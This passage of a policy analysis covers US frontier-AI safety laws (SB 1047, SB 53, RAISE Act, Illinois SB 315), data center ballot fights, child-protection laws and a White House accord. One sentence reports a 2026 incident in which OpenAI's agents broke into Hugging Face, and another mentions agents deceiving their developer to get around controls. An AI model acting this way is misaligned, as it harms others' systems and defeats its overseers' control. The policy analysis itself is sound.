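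Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, supporters and opponents were both looking to the new Congress, where the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. The defense bill was once more the main chance to pass something on AI before January, but the provisions lawmakers were circulating concerned exports of advanced chips to China. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a proposed Senate amendment would ban some of those exports, while the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. An export ban is aimed at China and takes no power from the states, so it avoids the dispute that stopped the other bills.

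None of the three panelists on December 1 expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers thought some narrower federal action was likely. Fiefia, who will enter the Utah Senate in January, plans to bring back the bill that the White House opposed.

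## Frontier-safety laws and what was given up to pass them

The FRONTIER Act would partly override the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In California and New York, the legislature first passed a stronger bill, which the governor refused to accept. The sponsors then gave up most of the duties that went beyond disclosing risks. Illinois has since required an annual audit by an outside organization, a duty the other two states had dropped.

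### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, presented SB 1047 as moderate. He called it a "commonsense measure" to put into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was more demanding than that suggests. It would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

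SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but mainly requires disclosure. The table compares the two bills, using the final text of SB 53 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow the company's own safety framework |
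| Liability | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty, but the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors |
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety protocol; show the attorney general the full version on request | Publish the framework and a report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
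| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

The sponsors gave up most on liability. SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, those penalties could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for the law's full duties.

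SB 53 also lets each company write its own standard. The law sets no maximum level of risk. The state can fine a large developer for violating its published framework, but a vague framework would be hard to violate.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have counted the theft of a model, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts theft or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would probably have met SB 1047's definition. Nobody has reported injuries from it, so under SB 53 it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

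SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few places. It requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally, which SB 1047 did not. It also helps whistleblowers in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

#### Who supported and opposed the two bills

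SB 1047's sponsors (in California, outside groups that help promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

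SB 53 had nearly the same sponsors. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The companies' positions changed more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European rules as complying with California's. Trade groups such as Chamber of Progress still lobbied against it.

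The concessions seem to have won over few legislators. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on its successor, SB 53. Newsom did change his position, vetoing SB 1047 and signing SB 53.

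In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. But SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, so this objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition from companies probably mattered more.

Newsom could also point to a group of experts he had convened after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopted key elements of their report. The law did not include third-party audits, which the experts had also recommended, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

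Both bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. SB 53 gives labor representatives three of the 14 seats on the body that will design it, and people such as ethicists and consumer advocates another three. This gave groups with little interest in catastrophic risk a stake in the bill, although the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

#### The polls on SB 1047

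The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times in July and August 2024 and found that 59, 65 and 70 percent supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against.

The wording differed enough to explain the gap. The institute described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave California.

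The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the institute's. The bill could have covered developers that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying an existing one, but few small startups spend that much. The Chamber's claim about an agency was closer to the truth, at least for an early version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. By August, the bill would have created only a nine-member board inside an existing agency. The institute's wording, though, left out the costs that opponents cared about.

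The polls together suggest that most Californians liked the idea of safety tests but had no firm opinion of this bill. Newsom could therefore veto it without much fear of losing votes. The sponsors' later concessions also show that a clause could be dropped even if it was popular. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 86 percent of voters wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems, but SB 53 does not require one.

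### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The votes listed in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a supporter's commentary, total 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Mowshowitz cites 84 percent public support for the bill but acknowledges that few people considered the issue important.

The bill lost duties before and after that vote. The table compares an early version published by the New York State Senate with the version that passed and its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

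| Provision | Early version | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |

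Published accounts disagree about when audits were dropped from the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the 2026 amendments removed. But MultiState reports that an earlier amendment had already removed both, and Mowshowitz's account of the bill as passed includes neither. MultiState is probably right, so legislators probably gave up audits before the governor began to negotiate. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, said that existing labor law covered most of what the whistleblower section would have protected.

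The legislators also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model. Under the early version, a developer could be held responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the version that passed, it could be held responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm.

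Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before it passed. Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice" for 9,000 AI startups in New York, but Mowshowitz expected it to apply to only a few large developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and MultiState writes that Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless they replaced the bill's whole text with California's law. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry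 and to the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

The sponsors saved some of the bill. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened Hochul's proposed rewrite before she signed the bill in December. The final law gives developers three days to report most critical incidents, compared with 15 under California's SB 53, and allows larger penalties for repeat violations. Given these differences, the New York Law Journal (2025) was too harsh in arguing that the law went no further in substance than SB 53.

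New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay fees toward its costs. The office can write new rules, including further reporting requirements. In Downs's account of public attention, agencies usually outlast the interest that created them, so the office could matter more than some of the duties the sponsors lost if future governors appoint people who want to use its powers.

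### Illinois and the return of audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the laws of California and New York, but it adds an audit requirement that neither contains. Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Most of its other duties start in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

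The bill had little opposition. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it passed the Illinois House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety without national standards to guide them.

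TechNet's concern is reasonable, but the audits' limited scope makes it less serious. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release a dangerous model. He wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release. That would be a much larger concession by companies, and TechNet's objection would apply to it much more strongly.

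OpenAI supported the Illinois law even though its president was a major donor to Leading the Future, which campaigned against Bores in the same year. Companies have less reason to fight a law that resembles one they already have to follow in California and another due to take effect in New York. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for the three states in "advancing aligned frameworks". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so similar laws there could work almost like a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws already have this effect.

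### A law cut back and a bill that failed

Bargaining over an AI law can continue after the governor signs it, as it did with Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It placed duties on both the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then passed a weaker replacement in May, before the original took effect.

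Colorado's experience shows that a long delay gives opponents a second chance, and in the Illinois law the audits have the longest delay. But Illinois's likelihood of retreating can't be judged from Colorado, because Colorado's act affected many employers, lenders and other businesses, each of which could complain to a local legislator. A frontier-safety law affects a few very large developers, and two of the best known supported the one in Illinois.

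Utah's frontier-safety bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable". New York's sponsors could bargain with Governor Hochul because she was willing to sign some version of their bill. Fiefia, the Utah sponsor, probably had nothing to offer opponents who rejected his whole approach.

| Bill | Main supporters | Main concession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | AI safety groups, Economic Security California Action, SAG-AFTRA | A board in place of a new oversight body | Vetoed, September 2024 |
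| California SB 53 | Nearly the same sponsors, plus Anthropic | No audits, shutdown duty or general duty of care | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bores, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, AI safety advocates | No audits or ban on releasing dangerous models | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Secure AI Project, OpenAI, Anthropic | Auditors check companies against their own frameworks | Signed, July 2026 |
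| Colorado AI Act | Consumer and labor groups | Weaker duties after two years of objections | Signed 2024, replaced May 2026 |
| Utah frontier-safety bill | Fiefia and a unanimous House committee | No deal with the White House | Died in the Senate, 2026 |

### Did modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of compromise can cite Illinois. SB 53 already made large developers write safety frameworks, and the RAISE Act was due to do the same from January 2027, so the Illinois legislature could require an outside check on frameworks that companies had to write anyway. MultiState had predicted in January 2026 that AI safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws. The FRONTIER Act, which draws on state laws and requires audits, suggests that the idea has also reached Congress.

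This is plausible, but one state is weak evidence for it. By the time Illinois acted, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous a cyberweapon to release publicly, and one of the bill's sponsors cited this in arguing for it. Pritzker may also have been more willing than Newsom or Hochul to sign an audit requirement. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the earlier laws.

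The Illinois law is weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed almost two years earlier. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether developers met a legal duty to take reasonable care, not only whether they followed their own frameworks. No developer has yet had to undergo an Illinois audit, and Congress or the Illinois legislature could remove the requirement before 2028.

The opposite view is that modest laws let politicians take credit for acting and reduce the pressure for stronger ones. There is good evidence that governors took credit. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both public safety and innovation. Newsom's signing statement offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Hochul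 wrote that she cared about protecting people from AI and the federal government did not. Neither governor's claim depended on how much the law reduced risk, as Mayhew's theory would predict.

There is less evidence that pressure then fell. Illinois and Congress took up further bills after SB 53. Probably few voters have heard of any of these laws, so the laws are unlikely to have satisfied many of them. Legislators and donors follow the subject more closely and might decide that the problem has been dealt with, but no available poll or study measures whether they did.

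New York provides the best evidence that a modest law can hold back a stronger one. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time Hochul began to negotiate, she could offer SB 53 as a replacement and argue for consistency between states without rejecting regulation. Illinois legislators used SB 53 as a starting point and added to it. SB 53 seems to have moved other states toward its own requirements, which weakened New York's stronger bill and probably made it easier to pass any law in Illinois. Without SB 53, though, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act.

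Whether a group should accept a modest law also depends on its chances if it refuses. Let $m$ be the amount by which the modest law reduces risk and $S$ the amount by which a strong law would. Let $r$ be the chance of getting the strong law later if the group accepts the modest one now, and $q$ the chance if it holds out. Ignoring the cost of delay, accepting is better when

$$m + r(S - m) > qS$$

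Suppose, with invented numbers, that the modest law has a value of $m = 3$ and the strong law a value of $S = 10$. If holding out has a 20 percent chance of success, its expected value is 2, so the group should accept the modest law even if that rules out a strong one later. If holding out has a 60 percent chance, its expected value is 6, and the group should accept only if it would still have at least a 43 percent chance of getting the strong law later. The fear that modest laws reduce pressure should therefore affect the decision mainly when a group has a realistic chance of winning without compromise.

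California's sponsors probably had little chance of getting a stronger law by holding out. Newsom had already vetoed one strong bill, and the 48 votes for it in the 80-member Assembly fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. New York's sponsors had a better case for holding out, because the RAISE Act had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. But some legislators who had voted for it would probably have refused to override a governor of their own party, especially on an issue that few voters considered important.

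### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom's Labour government has not introduced a frontier bill, and governors and vetoes cannot explain why. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It then won a large majority in the House of Commons, which usually allows a British government to pass the bills it wants. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 85 percent of British adults supported stronger laws to make AI safe.

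The most likely explanation is that ministers see little electoral risk in waiting and worry that strict rules would discourage investment. The government's AI Security Institute also already tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation, which partly substitutes for a law. The British case suggests that removing the filibuster or the veto would not be enough to produce a frontier-safety law in the United States if voters still paid little attention to the issue.

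The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. For the most capable models, these include testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

Rules on everyday uses of AI, which burden thousands of businesses, ran into delays in both the EU and Colorado, while rules for a few frontier developers took effect on schedule in the EU and California. A law on catastrophic risk may be harder to explain to voters than a law on hiring software, but it gives far fewer businesses a reason to ask for a delay.

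## Data centers, child protection and voluntary pledges as easier measures

Voters can see a data center, and they readily understand a law that protects children. A president can quickly announce an agreement with technology executives without Congress. Politicians of both parties have taken up data center policies, child protection laws and voluntary pledges. These measures differ in who gets the credit, who pays, and how much they address severe AI risk.

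### Opposition to local data centers

In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, as Nazzaro and Frazin report. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent were opposed, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*. The August survey of 1,000 adults found 65 percent opposed, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. The University of Texas found only 57 percent of Texas voters opposed in August, with 30 percent in favor, according to CBS News' *New polling on data centers*. Part of the difference comes from people who took no side, since about two-thirds of the Texans who did were opposed.

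These polls asked about the respondent's own community, and a person can object to a data center nearby but be happy for another state to have it. The Texas respondents worried about their water and energy bills but also thought data centers could help the economy.

Few opponents of data centers mention AI. Only 13 percent of respondents in the August survey cited distrust of AI or the industry, though that figure may be too low because people answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first. CBS News found in its exit poll that views of data centers were connected to views of AI. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas poll, thinks the issue has become a focus for unease about AI and dislike of large corporations.

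Politicians have a clear reason to respond to opposition to data centers. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Pew found that 58 percent of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes or communities. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) describes an Alabama candidate for governor who called fears about data centers "bullcrap" in July and was running on strict regulation by October.

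### What voters approved in November

Talking Points Memo reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures, which is roughly right about the scale of the industry's defeat, but the exact count is uncertain. Reason also counts 41 measures but says the industry's opponents lost two. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites a tracker with 46 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a later count of 47.

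| Reported by | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talking Points Memo | 41 | Voters approved 40 |
| Reason | 41 | Opponents of data centers won all but two |
| Tom's Hardware | 46 | All 33 limits on course to pass; 11 of 13 proposals to allow data centers on course to fail |
| WOWO | 47 | 44 places against data centers, one in favor, two still counting |

"Approved" is also inaccurate for some of these results. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents won because voters rejected four zoning changes that would have let developers build.

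Reports conflict on the result in North Berwick, Maine. O'Connor, in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, reports that 78 percent of voters there approved a permanent ban. Budion, in *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*, reports that the ban failed by 1,698 votes to 738. Even if Budion accidentally reversed the vote totals, the reports would still disagree, because the ban would have received 70 percent. If Budion is right, opponents of data centers lost at least two measures, as Reason says.

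The Ohio and Maine measures were all local, although Talking Points Memo's references to a moratorium "in Maine" and a ban "in Ohio" could easily suggest statewide measures. At least seven Maine towns adopted 180-day pauses to give themselves time to write rules. Governor Janet Mills had vetoed a statewide pause that would have lasted until November 2027, according to MultiState. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban.

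Ohio had 21 ballot questions on data centers in 18 communities. Wilmington had four, which would explain the difference. Eleven of the questions were bans (twelve by another count), which passed with about 73 percent on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Trenton's measure, which is typical, prohibits data centers that use more than 25 megawatts inside the city limits, and 80 percent of voters supported it, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The village of Perry chose conditions instead. It will hold developers financially accountable for their promises about jobs and tax revenue, and will limit size, noise and environmental damage where it grants a tax break, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026).

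Some measures elsewhere were stricter. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

These places were not a random sample of the country, because someone in each cared enough to put a question on the ballot. Still, the results are close to what the exit poll would predict. In *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, Trish reports an average margin of 49 points, meaning about 75 percent voted for restrictions. Conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, both voted for bans.

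Many of these towns also had little to lose by voting for a ban. O'Connor notes that most of the Maine towns were unlikely ever to attract a large data center, and that some voters learned of the question only at the polling place. Harwood, North Dakota, risked losing tax revenue, because a developer had already started building there and officials warned that new restrictions could lead the developer to detach the site from the town. About three-quarters of voters there rejected the measure. The town's wording may have contributed, since even the measure's organizer said he would have voted no on the question as worded.

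### Abbott's change of position in Texas

In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". On June 10, 2026, he opened a rally on property taxes near Tyler by saying he did not want data centers in rural neighborhoods. In August he announced the state would stop issuing permits for them.

The pause did little to protect him. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had made his support for tax breaks a main theme of her campaign. Texas kept issuing some permits, so she called it a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. In the August poll, 24 percent of Texas voters approved of how state leaders and the legislature had handled data centers, and 45 percent disapproved. Hinojosa won in November, ending decades of Republican control of the state.

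Abbott's race shows a limit to visible regulation. He could announce a popular measure quickly, but he could not erase his record, and an opponent without that record could promise something stronger. Data centers did not necessarily cost him the election, since Republicans did badly almost everywhere and he might have lost by more without the pause.

Other governors-elect have made similar promises, including Amy Acton of Ohio, who has proposed a conditional moratorium. Such promises matter more for AI development in Texas and Ohio than in Maine, because developers want to build far more in those two states.

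### The federal law on data center costs

Congress has also acted on data centers, in a law that will probably help companies build more of them. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in a procedural vote, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill passed the Senate on November 19 by 62 to 33 and the House on December 1 by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later.

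The law requires data centers to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. But it speeds up federal approval of data centers, power plants and pipelines, and restricts lawsuits against them. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the bill, said about a quarter of it dealt with transmission and data center costs, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026).

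This structure let many politicians claim credit for different things. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic co-author, could say that data centers would pay for their power, and Republicans could say they had cut red tape. Labor unions, clean energy companies, fossil fuel groups and large technology companies supported the bill, while many tribes and environmental groups opposed it. Most Democrats in Congress voted against it, but WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that 14 Democratic senators and one independent voted for it.

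The technology companies gave up little. Trump had already persuaded them to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to pay for their own power, so the law partly required what they had promised. In return, they got faster approvals. The law was a defeat for anyone who hoped that anger about data centers would slow AI.

An earlier bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, dealt only with costs. It passed its House committee 52 to 0 in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). It passed easily partly because it required little. State regulators would have to consider a federal standard on costs but could then reject it, as E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* explains. Its Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, still lost his seat in November.

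### Children and intimate images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is among the most popular federal laws on AI. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish those that fail to. The Senate passed the bill without objection. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it in May.

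Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta and other large platforms supported it. The main objections came from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that platforms would remove lawful material because they had little time to check complaints.

The act burdens people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but it doesn't require companies that build image generators to stop them from making such images. A politician can therefore support protecting people from one use of AI without committing to regulate AI developers. This helps explain how Cruz could sponsor the act and then, within weeks, lead the Senate effort to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

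State laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, do impose duties on the chatbots' operators. New York requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, has similar rules. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexual content and remind the user to take breaks. The bill passed the state Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1.

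Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that it might amount to a total ban on children's use of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed AB 1064 and had dropped its support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it. Newsom had treated frontier AI similarly, vetoing SB 1047 and signing the milder SB 53. Child protection bills have an easier path, but companies can still get the weaker version.

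The federal GUARD Act resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025 with the support of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for offering chatbots that encourage minors to commit suicide or engage in sexual conduct. It has not become law. The age checks would also affect every adult user, which gives privacy groups a reason to join technology companies in opposing the bill.

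A bill can fail even after passing one chamber by a huge majority. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies design their products to reduce harm to children, but the House never voted on it. Platforms had much more reason to fight this bill than the Take It Down Act, which required them to remove particular images, because it threatened the way they keep people's attention.

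None of these child-protection measures requires a company to test whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. They might make companies monitor their models more closely, but a chatbot that is safe for a 14-year-old can still run on a model that is very good at hacking.

### The White House accord

Of the three kinds of action, the White House accord comes closest to the concerns of AI safety groups. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed principles that call for internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord was also the easiest to arrange because it needed no vote.

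The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government cannot fine a company for breaking it. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could look for another auditor.

The accord let Trump show voters that he had acted, five weeks before an election and after a summer of security incidents, without giving up his opposition to strict rules. The companies can cite it in response to demands for legislation. They will pay for any auditing they do, but they can stop auditing if a competitor stops.

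A pledge can still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, if the agency's leaders choose to. Under SB 53, California could enforce the accord's commitments against a large developer that copied them into its published safety framework.

It is less clear whether pledges delay laws. The promise to pay for power came before a law that requires it, so that pledge did not prevent legislation. But voters were angry about electricity bills throughout, and there is no comparable public pressure for audits of AI developers. Data center companies tried the same approach again after the November votes, when Infrastructure for America, an industry group, published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including paying for power and using less water. Its spokesman urged communities to regulate data centers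 instead of banning them.

### Could these measures reduce severe risk indirectly?

#### Slower growth in computing

Data center restrictions could reduce severe risk by slowing the growth of computing power for training and running advanced models. So far the effect looks small. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online by 2027.

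A rough calculation shows what such a loss would mean. If total computing capacity doubles every $T$ months and restrictions permanently remove a fraction $f$ of it, companies reach any given level of capacity later by

$$\text{Delay} = T \log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If capacity doubles every 12 months, a 6 percent loss causes a delay of about one month, and a 30 percent loss a delay of about six. Even one month is a high estimate, because it treats the 6 percent as a share of all capacity, including existing data centers, and assumes that nobody replaces the lost projects.

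Local opposition may have a larger effect than the bans alone. Mother Jones cites an estimate by the climate news site Heatmap that developers canceled projects worth more than $260 billion in 2026. But some of those projects may have failed for other reasons, and a developer that gives up one site can look for another. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU.

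Relocation is a serious problem for this argument. An industry representative in Ohio said he hoped lawmakers would not "send us to other states". A national moratorium would stop companies from moving between states, but they could still build abroad, where American officials would have less control over security. Trump evidently considers this possible, since he threatened after the election to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas.

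The limits are also based on power, which is the wrong measure for AI safety. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data center that stores family photographs and one of the same size that trains a dangerous model. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, and some of those would fit under the Ohio limits.

#### Precedents and allies

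Child-protection laws are more useful than zoning bans as legal precedents. SB 243 lets people sue a chatbot operator if its violation of the law injures them, while SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. If courts uphold chatbot laws, legislators will have a tested model for making AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Courts could also strike down some of these laws as restrictions on free speech, and companies would then cite those rulings against other AI laws. A zoning ban offers less of a precedent either way, because towns' power to regulate buildings is already well established.

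According to a tracker cited by Mother Jones, at least 268 local groups in 37 states oppose data centers and have mobilized more than 300,000 people. That total comes from a site devoted to the opposition and may be too high, but opponents are clearly organizing as well as expressing their views in polls. In Ohio, a coalition called Conserve Ohio helped communities draft their measures and is now collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment. In Piqua, voters recalled three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center. No AI safety group has shown that it can remove politicians from office over a frontier-safety law.

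The aims of local campaigns against data centers limit what AI safety groups could achieve by allying with them. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who helped win a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI and objects to how the industry treats local communities. A company could satisfy her by building elsewhere and paying its own costs, without changing how it trains its models.

#### Competition for political attention

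Easier measures may also use up time that Congress could spend on severe risks. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, who supported the permitting law, told WBJB that the subject had taken up "congressional oxygen" for at least four years. The next Congress will probably return to data centers. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reports that his call exposed new divisions in Congress over how aggressively to regulate the industry. His committee could also claim jurisdiction over parts of a frontier-safety bill.

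But attention to AI can grow. Anger about data centers helped make AI a campaign issue, and Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier models as well as data centers. Since the start of 2025, Congress has passed a law on intimate images and another on data center costs, but none on frontier safety. The easier measures may have crowded out a frontier-safety law, but it might well have failed without them, because the White House was skeptical and there was a dispute over state powers that Congress didn't have to settle to pass the other two.

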